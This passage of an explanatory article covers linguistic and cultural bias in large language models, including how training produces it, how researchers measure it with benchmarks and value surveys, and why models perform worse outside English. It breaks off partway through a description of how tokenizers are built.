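# Linguistic and cultural bias in large language models, and the remedies proposed for it

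## What is meant by linguistic and cultural bias in a language model?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do many tools that translate, summarise documents or sort job applications. A model has linguistic bias if it systematically works better for some people than others, or evaluates them differently, depending on their language, dialect or style of writing. It has cultural bias if its answers systematically favour the values, knowledge or viewpoint of some societies. The two often occur together, but a model can have one without the other. For example, it might write faultless Hindi but default to a white dress for the bride when a user asks for help with a wedding.

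### How a language model is made

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage from its training texts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, in runs that last weeks or months.

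Nobody labels the texts at this stage as true or false, polite or rude. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, and a phrase or opinion that occurs often in the collection affects the weights more than one that occurs rarely. The linguist Jack Grieve writes in the University of Birmingham's *Understanding bias and discrimination in AI* (2025) that if the training texts often express harmful or inaccurate ideas about a social group, the model will reproduce them. Most of the texts also come from Western sources, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as the reason the models perform better in English.

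A pretrained model continues text, and it may well answer a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers, then having people rate or compare its answers and rewarding it for producing the kind they prefer. At this stage, the tastes of particular people shape the model. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, a review of ten years of research, note that datasets often reflect the opinions of those who created and labelled them, typically people with some social privilege. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks who supplies the example answers and whose judgements decide which answer is preferable. Suppose the raters all live in one country and compare two replies to a woman whose parents oppose her marriage. One reply tells her to follow her own wishes, the other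 to win her family over first. The model will tend to give the reply these raters prefer, including to users in Jakarta and Lagos.

The developer may then write a specification of how the model should behave, a company that builds a product on the model adds standing instructions, and the user's messages steer it further. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes these influences as layers, from the collection of texts up to the live conversation. A finding of bias therefore applies to a particular combination of layers, because the same underlying model can behave differently in a bank's chatbot and in a homework app.

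### Three problems with one name

In the simplest sense of the word, a language model is biased if it serves some users worse than others. Someone who writes in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, may get a less accurate answer than someone who asks the same question in English. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledges that AI models still perform better in English than in other languages. The gap between languages varies considerably. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives four sets of scores by language. In the strongest set, Hindi scores 99.4% and Yoruba 98.5%, a gap of less than one point. In the weakest, they score 96.6% and 87.0%, a gap of nearly ten points.

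A model shows worse judgement when it treats a writer less favourably because of how he or she writes. It may understand the text perfectly well, so better comprehension would not necessarily help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with invented loan applications, that Google's model Gemma 3 27B approved formally worded applications 4.4 percentage points more often than informally worded ones. In a real case, the person who loses out may never have used a language model, since the lender would be the one running it.

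The third problem is bias in the content of the answers. Neuman gives the example of a model that consistently appeals to rights, inclusion, tolerance and equality. He thinks these values may be defensible, but they also form a recognisable moral outlook, perhaps that of cosmopolitan liberalism or of the developers' professional world. A user who puts family duty or religious obligation first gets advice based on someone else's values, whatever language she uses. A model's knowledge can also favour some cultures over others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

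Linguistic bias as defined above covers both worse service and worse judgement, while cultural bias is the lean in values or knowledge. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), written for dictionary makers, distinguishes the two differently. It defines linguistic bias as a model's output favouring certain languages or linguistic features, for instance by projecting a dominant regional variety onto a smaller one. On this account, linguistic bias mainly distorts the description of a language, while cultural bias affects whose views become visible and count as legitimate.

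Linguistic and cultural bias are harder to separate in an experiment than in a definition. *Disentangling Linguistic and Cultural Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a plan for a study that had not yet collected data, proposes giving the model two kinds of instruction, one to reply in German and one to play a German who replies in English. If the answers shift under the first instruction, language is the more likely cause, and if they shift under the second, culture is. However, a model that plays a German may reveal its stereotype of Germans more than the outlook it has when nobody assigns it a role.

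### Difference and unfairness

The word "bias" was originally neutral. Ghosh and Wilson trace it to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weight that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought it into the study of computer systems with a moral meaning, applying it to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Researchers still use both the statistical and the moral sense, often in the same paper. Of the 189 papers on AI bias that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 155 (82%) gave no working definition. An earlier survey of 146 papers, *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), criticised their vague and inconsistent motives and urged researchers to state which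 behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a purely descriptive sense, to mean a systematic shift in decisions that some feature of the input causes. They measure it with matched pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, so that a difference in the output can be attributed to that feature. If *p*₁ is the share of applications the model approves with the feature and *p*₀ the share it approves without it, the effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the text presented applicants as proficient in English (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.8).

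That figure supports a claim about cause. Calling the effect unfair requires a further premise, that proficiency in English should not affect the decision, and no number of test applications can establish that. Most people would probably accept the premise for a loan when income and debts are equal, but hardly anyone would accept it for a job as a court interpreter. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat each feature they detect as something for a later audit to examine, and leave open whether it amounts to discrimination.

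Even the causal claim depends on each pair differing in only one feature. Rewriting an application in a less formal tone may also make the applicant sound less careful. The team used a second language model to screen for such side effects. This check removed 42% of the features they had meant to test, and they concede that some flawed pairs may have passed.

Identical treatment can also be unfair. A screening tool that deducts one point for every grammatical slip applies the same rule to everyone but penalizes people who write in a second language more. Neuman argues more generally that identical treatment can perpetuate unequal starting conditions, and that different treatment may be a necessary accommodation. There is also no single neutral measure of fairness. Equal accuracy for all groups, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing for every group cannot always hold at once,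 so someone has to choose among them and defend the choice.

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that every charge of bias is relative to a standard that it leaves unstated. In lending or hiring, something outside the model, such as a law, can supply that standard. Nothing supplies one when a user asks how strictly to raise a child, so for such cases they would rather drop the word "bias" and ask what position the model's answers come from. Neuman is more hopeful that a model might approach a "view from everywhere" that no single person can take, because it carries representations of many social identities and has none of its own. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model's output always reflects some particular position. Neuman supports much of this point himself when he warns that calling a model's universalist answers unbiased would turn one historically situated morality into the neutral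 baseline. The word remains usable for cultural bias, provided that whoever uses it names the comparison. Someone can check whether a model's answers are "closer to the answers of Americans than to those of Ethiopians in the same survey", but can't check whether it is "biased towards the West" without knowing what it is being compared with.

### Explainability, social sensitivity and high-risk AI

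Three further terms come up wherever people discuss remedies and rules.

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit a feature of the input that changed the decision, which makes that feature an unstated bias.

Social sensitivity is a model's ability to recognise and respect the norms of the society where it is used, and the subjects that may upset people there. If an employee in Japan asks for help apologising to an older colleague, a socially sensitive model would take age and rank into account without assuming that all Japanese workplaces are alike.

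Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is designed for any of the uses on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and asylum. The law attaches special duties to such systems.

Social sensitivity has no settled technical or legal definition. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper, so two tests with the same label may measure different things. *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2024) uses a related but broader idea, technology that can respond to the social signals in language and its surroundings. Part of the difficulty is the word "culture" itself, which *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) calls an "essentially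 contested concept", a phrase borrowed from earlier scholarship. People who share a culture disagree about what belongs to it, and the culture itself changes over time.

### An employer and two applicants

Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll clerk, receives several hundred applications and has a language model score each one. Two applicants have the same certificate, the same record and five years of experience each. One writes, "I cut payroll errors by a third." The other, who learned English as an adult, writes, "I believe I was able to cut payroll errors by perhaps a third." A reader who considered only the facts would rank them equally.

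A language model may judge the same content differently when its presentation changes. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models interview answers with the same content in hedged and in confident wording. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale, and the confident ones 3.28. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without altering their qualifications. The most accurate of the six small open models they tested changed 29.6% of its decisions between paired candidates. These changes show that the decisions are unstable, but they may correct mistakes as easily as introduce them, and they do not show that any group of people is disadvantaged. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines group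 differences more directly, using anonymised résumés that differed only in the line listing the applicant's languages. Results still varied with the ethnic group that the language suggested.

All three problems could affect the payroll clerk. If the employer accepts applications in other languages, the model may misread one written in Yoruba. It may mark down the hedged English. If the form asks about a time the applicant disagreed with a manager, the model may score the answer by the norms of workplaces where open disagreement counts as a strength.

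Whether a lower score for the hedged application would be unfair depends on the job. If the job were drafting press releases in English, the wording would be part of the qualification. For payroll work, the employer would have to show that confident phrasing goes with accurate payslips, which seems unlikely. *AI Insights*, the British government's guidance on bias in language models, starts employment screening at "high" on its own risk scale, which is separate from the EU's. The rejected applicant sees neither the score nor the other application. Someone has to run both versions through the model to find out whether the wording made the difference.

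## How is the bias measured across languages and cultures, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

A matched-pair test gives a model two job applications that differ in only one respect and compares the results. Within one language, this is the most direct way to show what caused a decision. Across languages, the cause is harder to isolate, because an English application and its Yoruba translation also differ in wording, length and number of tokens, and any of these could change the score. Paired job applications also can't show whether a model knows what people in Lagos serve at a wedding, or whose morals its advice reflects. To find that out, researchers test models' knowledge, look for stereotypes, give them opinion surveys or read logs of real conversations.

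### Tests of knowledge

The easiest way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English test. Researchers often choose MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score in Hindi than in English suggests that the model handles Hindi less well. But the Hindi version still includes questions about American history and law.

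Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of the test has this problem. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total, and asked 200 annotators whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if half or more of them chose it. By this standard, 28% of the questions required such knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities and very small in the sciences. Among questions with a single cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. Among those with a single regional label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. One subject, Moral Scenarios, explicitly asks for judgements by American moral standards.

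Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on its culturally neutral questions, and on its culture-bound questions. Within a language, the neutral ranking differed from the overall ranking by 3.4 rank changes on average, and the culture-bound ranking by 5.7. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts comparisons between models. But some of the gap between the two figures arises because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, which naturally brings their ranking closer to the overall one. More than half of the culture-bound questions also come from the humanities, where some models may be stronger. The experiment shows that rankings depend on the choice of questions, but it is weaker evidence that culture is the reason.

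The alternative is to collect questions that local people wrote for local people. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams, including university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing exams and driving tests. They labelled 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as mathematics and physics questions. Another 18.8% concerned local laws and procedures, 16.4% concerned culture or history, and the rest might depend on local practice. The labels are coarse because the team assigned them to whole exams. A bigger drawback is that the questions differ between languages, so if a model scores lower in Persian than in Greek, the Persian exams may just be harder.

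For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about daily life, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Normally five people answered each question, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches one of theirs. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* matches this benchmark's results. That gap is between results for questions in English and questions in Amharic, so it combines poor knowledge of Ethiopia with weakness in Amharic. For cultures with low-resource languages, the models did better when the questions were in English, which suggests that language accounts for part of the gap.

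Five people's answers are also a weak standard. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five, so another Ethiopian might well be marked wrong on some of the questions about Ethiopia.

### Tests of stereotypes

Many stereotype tests are based on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers wrote in English for the United States. BBQ asks each question in two kinds of context, as *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German version, explains. For example, the first context might say only that a Turkish and a German student sat an exam, and the question is who failed. The correct answer is "unknown", so a model that regularly names the Turkish student is relying on a stereotype. The second context adds that the German student failed, which tests whether the stereotype overrides the evidence.

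A stereotype that Americans recognise may mean nothing in Korea. KoBBQ, the Korean version of BBQ, therefore kept, altered or dropped each American template, added new ones and surveyed Koreans to check the groups it had chosen. According to *BanglaBBQ* (2026), KoBBQ found that a machine-translated BBQ measures bias differently from the adapted one. MBBQ allows comparison across English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish by keeping only stereotypes common among speakers of those languages, according to *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025). This leaves out local stereotypes. Even a national test may be too broad, because some stereotypes belong to one part of a country, such as the "snooty" Tamil Brahmin that *BharatBBQ* (2025) cites from India.

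Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, started from the stereotypes themselves. They recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down stereotypes they knew and translated them through English into the other languages. The contributors also recorded where people recognise each one. The result is a set of 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, with contrasting sentences: "Boys like blue", for example, has the contrast "Girls like blue". The bias score compares how probable a model finds the two:

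score = (1/|*S*|) log *P*(*S* | *B*) − (1/|*C*|) log *P*(*C* | *B*)

Here *B* is the opening that both sentences share, *S* is the part found only in the stereotype, and *C* is the part found only in the contrast. Dividing by the number of tokens in each part, |*S*| and |*C*|, compensates for differences in length. A positive score means the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. The largest version of the Chinese model Qwen2 averaged 0.43 on Chinese stereotypes about women, while the smallest version averaged 0.1 on those about men.

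A high score does not always indicate a fault in the model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that "Thinness is regarded as a beauty standard" truthfully describes some societies, and that a common saying is probable because people often repeat it. Grammar also makes it harder to compare groups. In French, replacing "women" with "men" changes the adjective's ending too, so the sentences differ in more than the group. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) looked for SHADES stereotypes in which one group could be swapped for another without changing anything else, and found that 194 of the 304 qualified in English and 158 in Chinese.

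All these tests can detect only the stereotypes that someone thought to include. *StereoTales* (2026) instead lets models write freely in several languages and then searches the texts for associations between groups and traits.

### Value surveys

To find out whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers need a record of what people think. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked nationally representative samples in more than 90 countries standard questions about religion, family, politics and morals. A researcher can give a model the same questions and answer options, then calculate how far its answers are from those of respondents in each country.

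The simpler calculation compares averages. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, use a method that Tao and colleagues introduced. It takes ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride, and condenses the answers into two coordinates. One runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. Each country *c* becomes a point (*x*_c, *y*_c), the average position of its respondents, and the model *m* becomes a point (*x*_m, *y*_m). The distance between them is the ordinary distance on a map:

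*d* = √[(*x*_m − *x*_c)² + (*y*_m − *y*_c)²]

The other calculation compares distributions, meaning the share of answers that each option receives. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use the Wasserstein distance. For a question with *K* options in order, it is

*W* = |*F*_m(1) − *F*_c(1)| + … + |*F*_m(*K* − 1) − *F*_c(*K* − 1)|

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at option *k* or below. The result is the smallest amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how many answers move and how many steps they go. Dividing by *K* − 1 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This suits opinion questions, because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts for less than a shift to "strongly disagree".

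The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The following example uses invented numbers for how people in a country and a model answer when asked how far they agree that adult children should live near their parents.

| Answer | Country | Model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 (neutral) | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 40% | 0% |
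| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

The distance between the averages is zero. But to turn the country's answers into the model's, 80% of them have to move two steps each, so *W* is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, or 0.4 after dividing by four. A researcher who compared only the averages would report a perfect match, even though the model is nearly always neutral and nobody in the country is.

It is less obvious what should count as the distribution of a single model's answers. A researcher can ask the same question many times with some randomness, read off the probabilities the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister and colleagues in which the estimated percentages came closest to human data, though the same models often failed to reproduce those percentages when they answered as individuals.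 With the randomness off, a model typically gives the same answer every time, so its answers differ greatly from those of any divided population, whatever the model's values are.

### Logs of real conversations

Users ask a chatbot for help with things like telling their parents about an engagement, and its values appear in the advice it gives. Few ask it to rate its national pride from one to four, as a survey might. Logs of real conversations would show what people ask and how the chatbot answers, which no survey or multiple-choice test can do.

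However, conversation logs are poor evidence of why replies differ between languages. People who write in Hausa may ask about different things from people who write in English, so a difference between the replies may come from the questions. Someone also has to decide what a good reply would have been. A user who gives up after two useless answers disappears from the logs, which makes the model look better than it is. Conversations are also private, so outside researchers can study only those that users or companies agree to share. Logs are probably most useful as a source of realistic questions for controlled tests.

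### What translation does to a score

Translation errors are common enough to matter. Singh and colleagues had professionals check machine translations of MMLU into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. The professionals edited 38.5% of the questions, though some edits may only have improved the style.

A stereotype test is more delicate, since a single word can change the result. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, machine-translated 362 English test items into seven languages and gave them to ten small open models. The models assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped option on 63% of items in English but only 51% in Swahili. This difference does not necessarily mean that the models are fairer in Swahili.

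To check how much the scores change when the language stays the same, Kumar first reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The average score fell clearly further in Hindi, Korean and Swahili than after rewording, but not in Spanish. He then compared individual items. If the models were simply less biased in other languages, the items that scored highest in English should still tend to score highest in those languages. Items' English scores had a correlation of 0.48 with their scores after rewording, but only 0.23 with their scores after translation. Yet when he had the Hindi items reworded in Hindi, the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.84, so the Hindi scores are not just noise. In most of the languages, the models' preferences were also about as strong as in English, but they favoured the stereotype on different items,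 and these preferences partly cancelled out in the average. Kumar can't tell whether the models have learned different associations in each language or whether translation changed what the sentences convey.

Kumar had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check all 2,497 translations, and it rated 69% as fully faithful. The failures included translating the name "Ebony" as the wood. The faithful translations showed nearly the same drop as the full set, and translating the items back into English gave a consistent result. However, no native speaker reviewed the translations. This kind of check is least reliable in languages the judging model knows poorly, where it is most needed, because the model may miss the same nuances as the models under test.

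Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Augmented Evaluation of Bias in LLMs*, got the opposite result. Their four models passed 75.6% of bias tests in English and 61.1% in Luxembourgish, which they interpreted as more bias in the smaller language. But they scored answers mainly by searching for expected keywords, so a model could also fail because it misunderstood the question or phrased a harmless answer unexpectedly. GPT-4o, one of the four models, had also translated the tests. Kumar compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, while Buscemi and colleagues checked its answers for expected words. Neither result settles whether models are more prejudiced in smaller languages.

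### Option order, wording and forced choice

Mitchell and colleagues noticed that the model Bloomz often answered "no" when asked whether it agreed with a stereotype, and often "no" again when asked whether it disagreed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined this kind of instability systematically. They put 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. Neither change affects what the question means, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A model that looks closest to one country might therefore look closest to another when the options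 are reversed. People's answers also depend somewhat on format, and the team did not give the altered questions to people, so the experiment does not show that models are less consistent than human respondents.

Another experiment tested the models' preferences without asking directly about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that leaned towards opposite cultural poles, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Their preferences changed significantly on three dimensions when they had to give reasons before rating. Preferences also changed when the models rated letters separately instead of comparing them, and when they played a career coach or an applicant instead of a hiring manager, on three dimensions in each case. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had a significant but small effect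 on five dimensions. Preferences about power distance, the acceptance of unequal rank, barely changed in any of these tests.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few dimensions are enough to group countries by culture. When they grouped 65 countries by one or two dimensions, the match with a grouping by all six was close to chance, both for models' answers and for human survey data. This is a reason not to generalise about a culture from a handful of questions.

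Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country did not help much. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers differed from human answers, on average, 6.14 times as much as the countries' answers differed from one another. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, based on prompts that forced it to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", the model chose it every time.

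They take this as a sign that the format produced the apparent bias. But training may equally explain the neutral answer, since a model can learn in post-training that people object to any ranking of nationalities. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models which appear unbiased under direct questioning can retain biased associations. The right format depends on the use, because a chatbot can decline to rank two people but a screening system with one interview slot left has to choose. Free-text answers would avoid the problem of missing options, but someone then has to classify thousands of replies, and if another model does it, the doubts about model judges apply here too.

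### Countries and cultures

Most of these instruments use a country or a language as a substitute for a culture, but neither is a good one. When Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions in Korean, it scored 31.63 percentage points higher on those about South Korea than on those about North Korea. People within any country also disagree, and an average hides their disagreement.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, measures the disagreement. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to World Values Survey data from ten countries on 12 topics. They first calculate how closely each respondent's answers correlate with everyone else's. From this table of correlations they extract the single pattern that accounts for the most agreement (in mathematical terms, its first eigenvector). The share of the variation that this pattern explains shows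 how strong the consensus is. It is high if most people answer alike and low if they are fragmented. Each respondent *n* also receives a "competence" score *c*_n for how closely he or she follows the pattern. The consensus answer to a question is then an average weighted by competence:

consensus = Σ *c*_n *r*_n / Σ *c*_n

where *r*_n is the respondent's answer. "Competence" here means only agreement with the prevailing view. A well-informed dissenter scores low.

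Pothugunta and Lalor did this once for the people of each country and once for 60 sets of model answers, from ten models with six prompts each. This let them test separately whether the models reach the same consensus as the people and whether they agree with one another more than the people do. On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human one on 80% to 100% of questions, but their answers were more uniform than people's. On science and technology, the models' answers were also more uniform, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness, the models agreed with one another less than people did, especially in the countries they class as having a single culture, such as Japan and Greece. Comparing averages would not have distinguished these cases.

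There are two reasons to be cautious about the excess agreement. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and two to the Llama family, and models in the same family probably give similar answers for reasons unrelated to culture. The division into single-culture and multi-culture countries also relies on an index of ethnic diversity, which is only a rough guide to disagreement about values.

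### The case for surveys

Despite these problems, surveys have an advantage over the other instruments because large, representative samples of people have answered them. BLEnD typically relies on five people per question, and SHADES on 43 contributors. The World Values Survey also uses the same questions in many countries, which provides the explicit comparison needed to support a claim of cultural bias.

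Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plan before running a test, so that they can't choose the format with the most striking result afterwards, and that others deliberately try to overturn the result. Some precautions are easy to take. Eren and colleagues already average over several ways of describing the respondent. A researcher could also reverse the options, change the length of the scale, add and remove the neutral answer, and report only the comparisons between countries that hold in every version. A claim that a model is closer to the United States than to Ethiopia might hold, but a claim that it is closer to France than to Germany would be much less likely to, since the difference between those two countries may be smaller than the effect of reversing the options.

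## Why do language models work less well outside English?

Language models learn from far more English than any other language, in both pretraining and post-training. This is probably the main reason they work less well in other languages. The way they split text into tokens also makes them slower and more expensive to use in many languages, and may add to their errors. On exam questions, the best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English. The gap is still wide in small models, in translation between low-resource languages, and in tasks that take many steps.

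### How large the gap is now

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4's Yoruba score on MMLU, the translated exam test, was 78.9% of its English score. The small Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1%. The newest large and small Claude models reach 98.5% and 87.0%, respectively. Part of the rise may come from changes in the test conditions, since the older and newer figures use different translations and the newer models ran at their maximum reasoning effort. But a rise of 20 to 40 points probably also reflects better models.

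The gap was far larger a few years ago. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o gives results on a translated set of easy science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, answered 80.3% correctly in English and 6.1% in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o scored 94.8% in English and 71.4% in Amharic.

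For a recent comparison, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, used professional translations of five tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages. They class Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource and the other eight, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, as low-resource. On school maths problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | English | High-resource | Low-resource |
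|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

The last two models date from 2024, so their age may explain some of the difference. Small open models still matter because a clinic or school with little money can run one on its own computers.

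The leading models' scores fall more outside English in reading comprehension. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English, 85.2 in the high-resource languages and 81.7 in the low-resource ones. Some of these errors would matter little to a reader, because the test counts only answers copied exactly from the passage, and models often wrote Western digits where the passage used others, such as Burmese ones.

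Easy tests can hide gaps in a model's performance between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026) gave models algorithmic puzzles of adjustable difficulty and found nearly perfect scores in every language on the easy ones. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) also suggests that some popular tests have become too easy to detect differences in multilingual ability.

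Language models translate low-resource languages less accurately than high-resource ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed texts through a sequence of languages and back, then had a judge model score the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. Errors accumulate with each step, so a single translation would normally introduce fewer errors than these scores suggest.

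The gap is also wide when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by operating software. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on tasks such as ordering food and planning trips in 23 languages. Success rates were 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. The low-resource translations also received slightly lower quality ratings, which may explain part of the drop.

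Language models also work less well in widely spoken languages other than English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, including Spanish, German, Chinese and Hindi. The agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.7, the team attributed only 55% of the gap to the model, with 35% due to faulty translations in the test and 10% to mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, one task asked for events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and the agent failed every attempt in those languages.

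Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that larger models do not close the gap. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest. But the average score nearly doubled, so the gap narrowed slightly as a proportion of the English score. Based on their averages, the smallest model's score in the other languages was about 55% of its English score, and the largest model's was about 60%.

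### Less text and fewer raters

English makes up roughly half of web content, and the top ten languages together make up about 85% (Mor, 2025, *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*). Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counts 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because the full table has speaker estimates for only seven of these languages.

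Training data can be even more unevenly split between languages than the web. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that 89% of the training text for Llama 2, a 2023 model, was English. For current models, the split is often impossible to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and text generated by models.

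When a model has little training text in a language, it has few examples of how people use each word. Han and colleagues found an error of this kind in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, a related language. Given Ilocano maths problems about weeks, some models started reasoning about health. This was not the most common type of error, but it shows that a model can misread a word in one language because of its meaning in another.

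Training data may matter more than anything special about English. *XLGoBench* found that GLM-5.1, a model developed in China, did better in Chinese than in English on one task and about equally well in both languages on the others. This is only one model, but if English were simply easier for language models, GLM-5.1 should have done best in English too.

Post-training adds to the imbalance. It requires example answers and ratings, and Mor notes that most of the world's languages are absent from this stage. A developer who wants to improve medical answers in Khmer needs people who can write good answers and rate the model's. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for long-term funding of annotators, especially for endangered languages.

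Developers can partly replace human raters with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. But Caciolai and colleagues cite research in which reward models were much less accurate outside English, and other research in which models used to judge answers agreed less with people in low-resource languages. A model may therefore receive both less and worse feedback in Khmer. Problems can also go unnoticed. The same team points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking included no multilingual results.

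More data might not remove every difference. Three linguists who examined agents' work for a study by Caciolai and colleagues found that some of the most serious errors in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian arose because these languages lack articles or often leave the plural unmarked. An English user who writes "cancel the meeting" means one meeting, but a translation may not show whether the user means one or several. A careful human assistant would ask how many, but the agents tended to do too much.

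### What the tokenizer adds

Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, by running a simple procedure on a sample of text:

1. Start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text.
2. Find the two units that most often occur side by side, and merge them into one new token.
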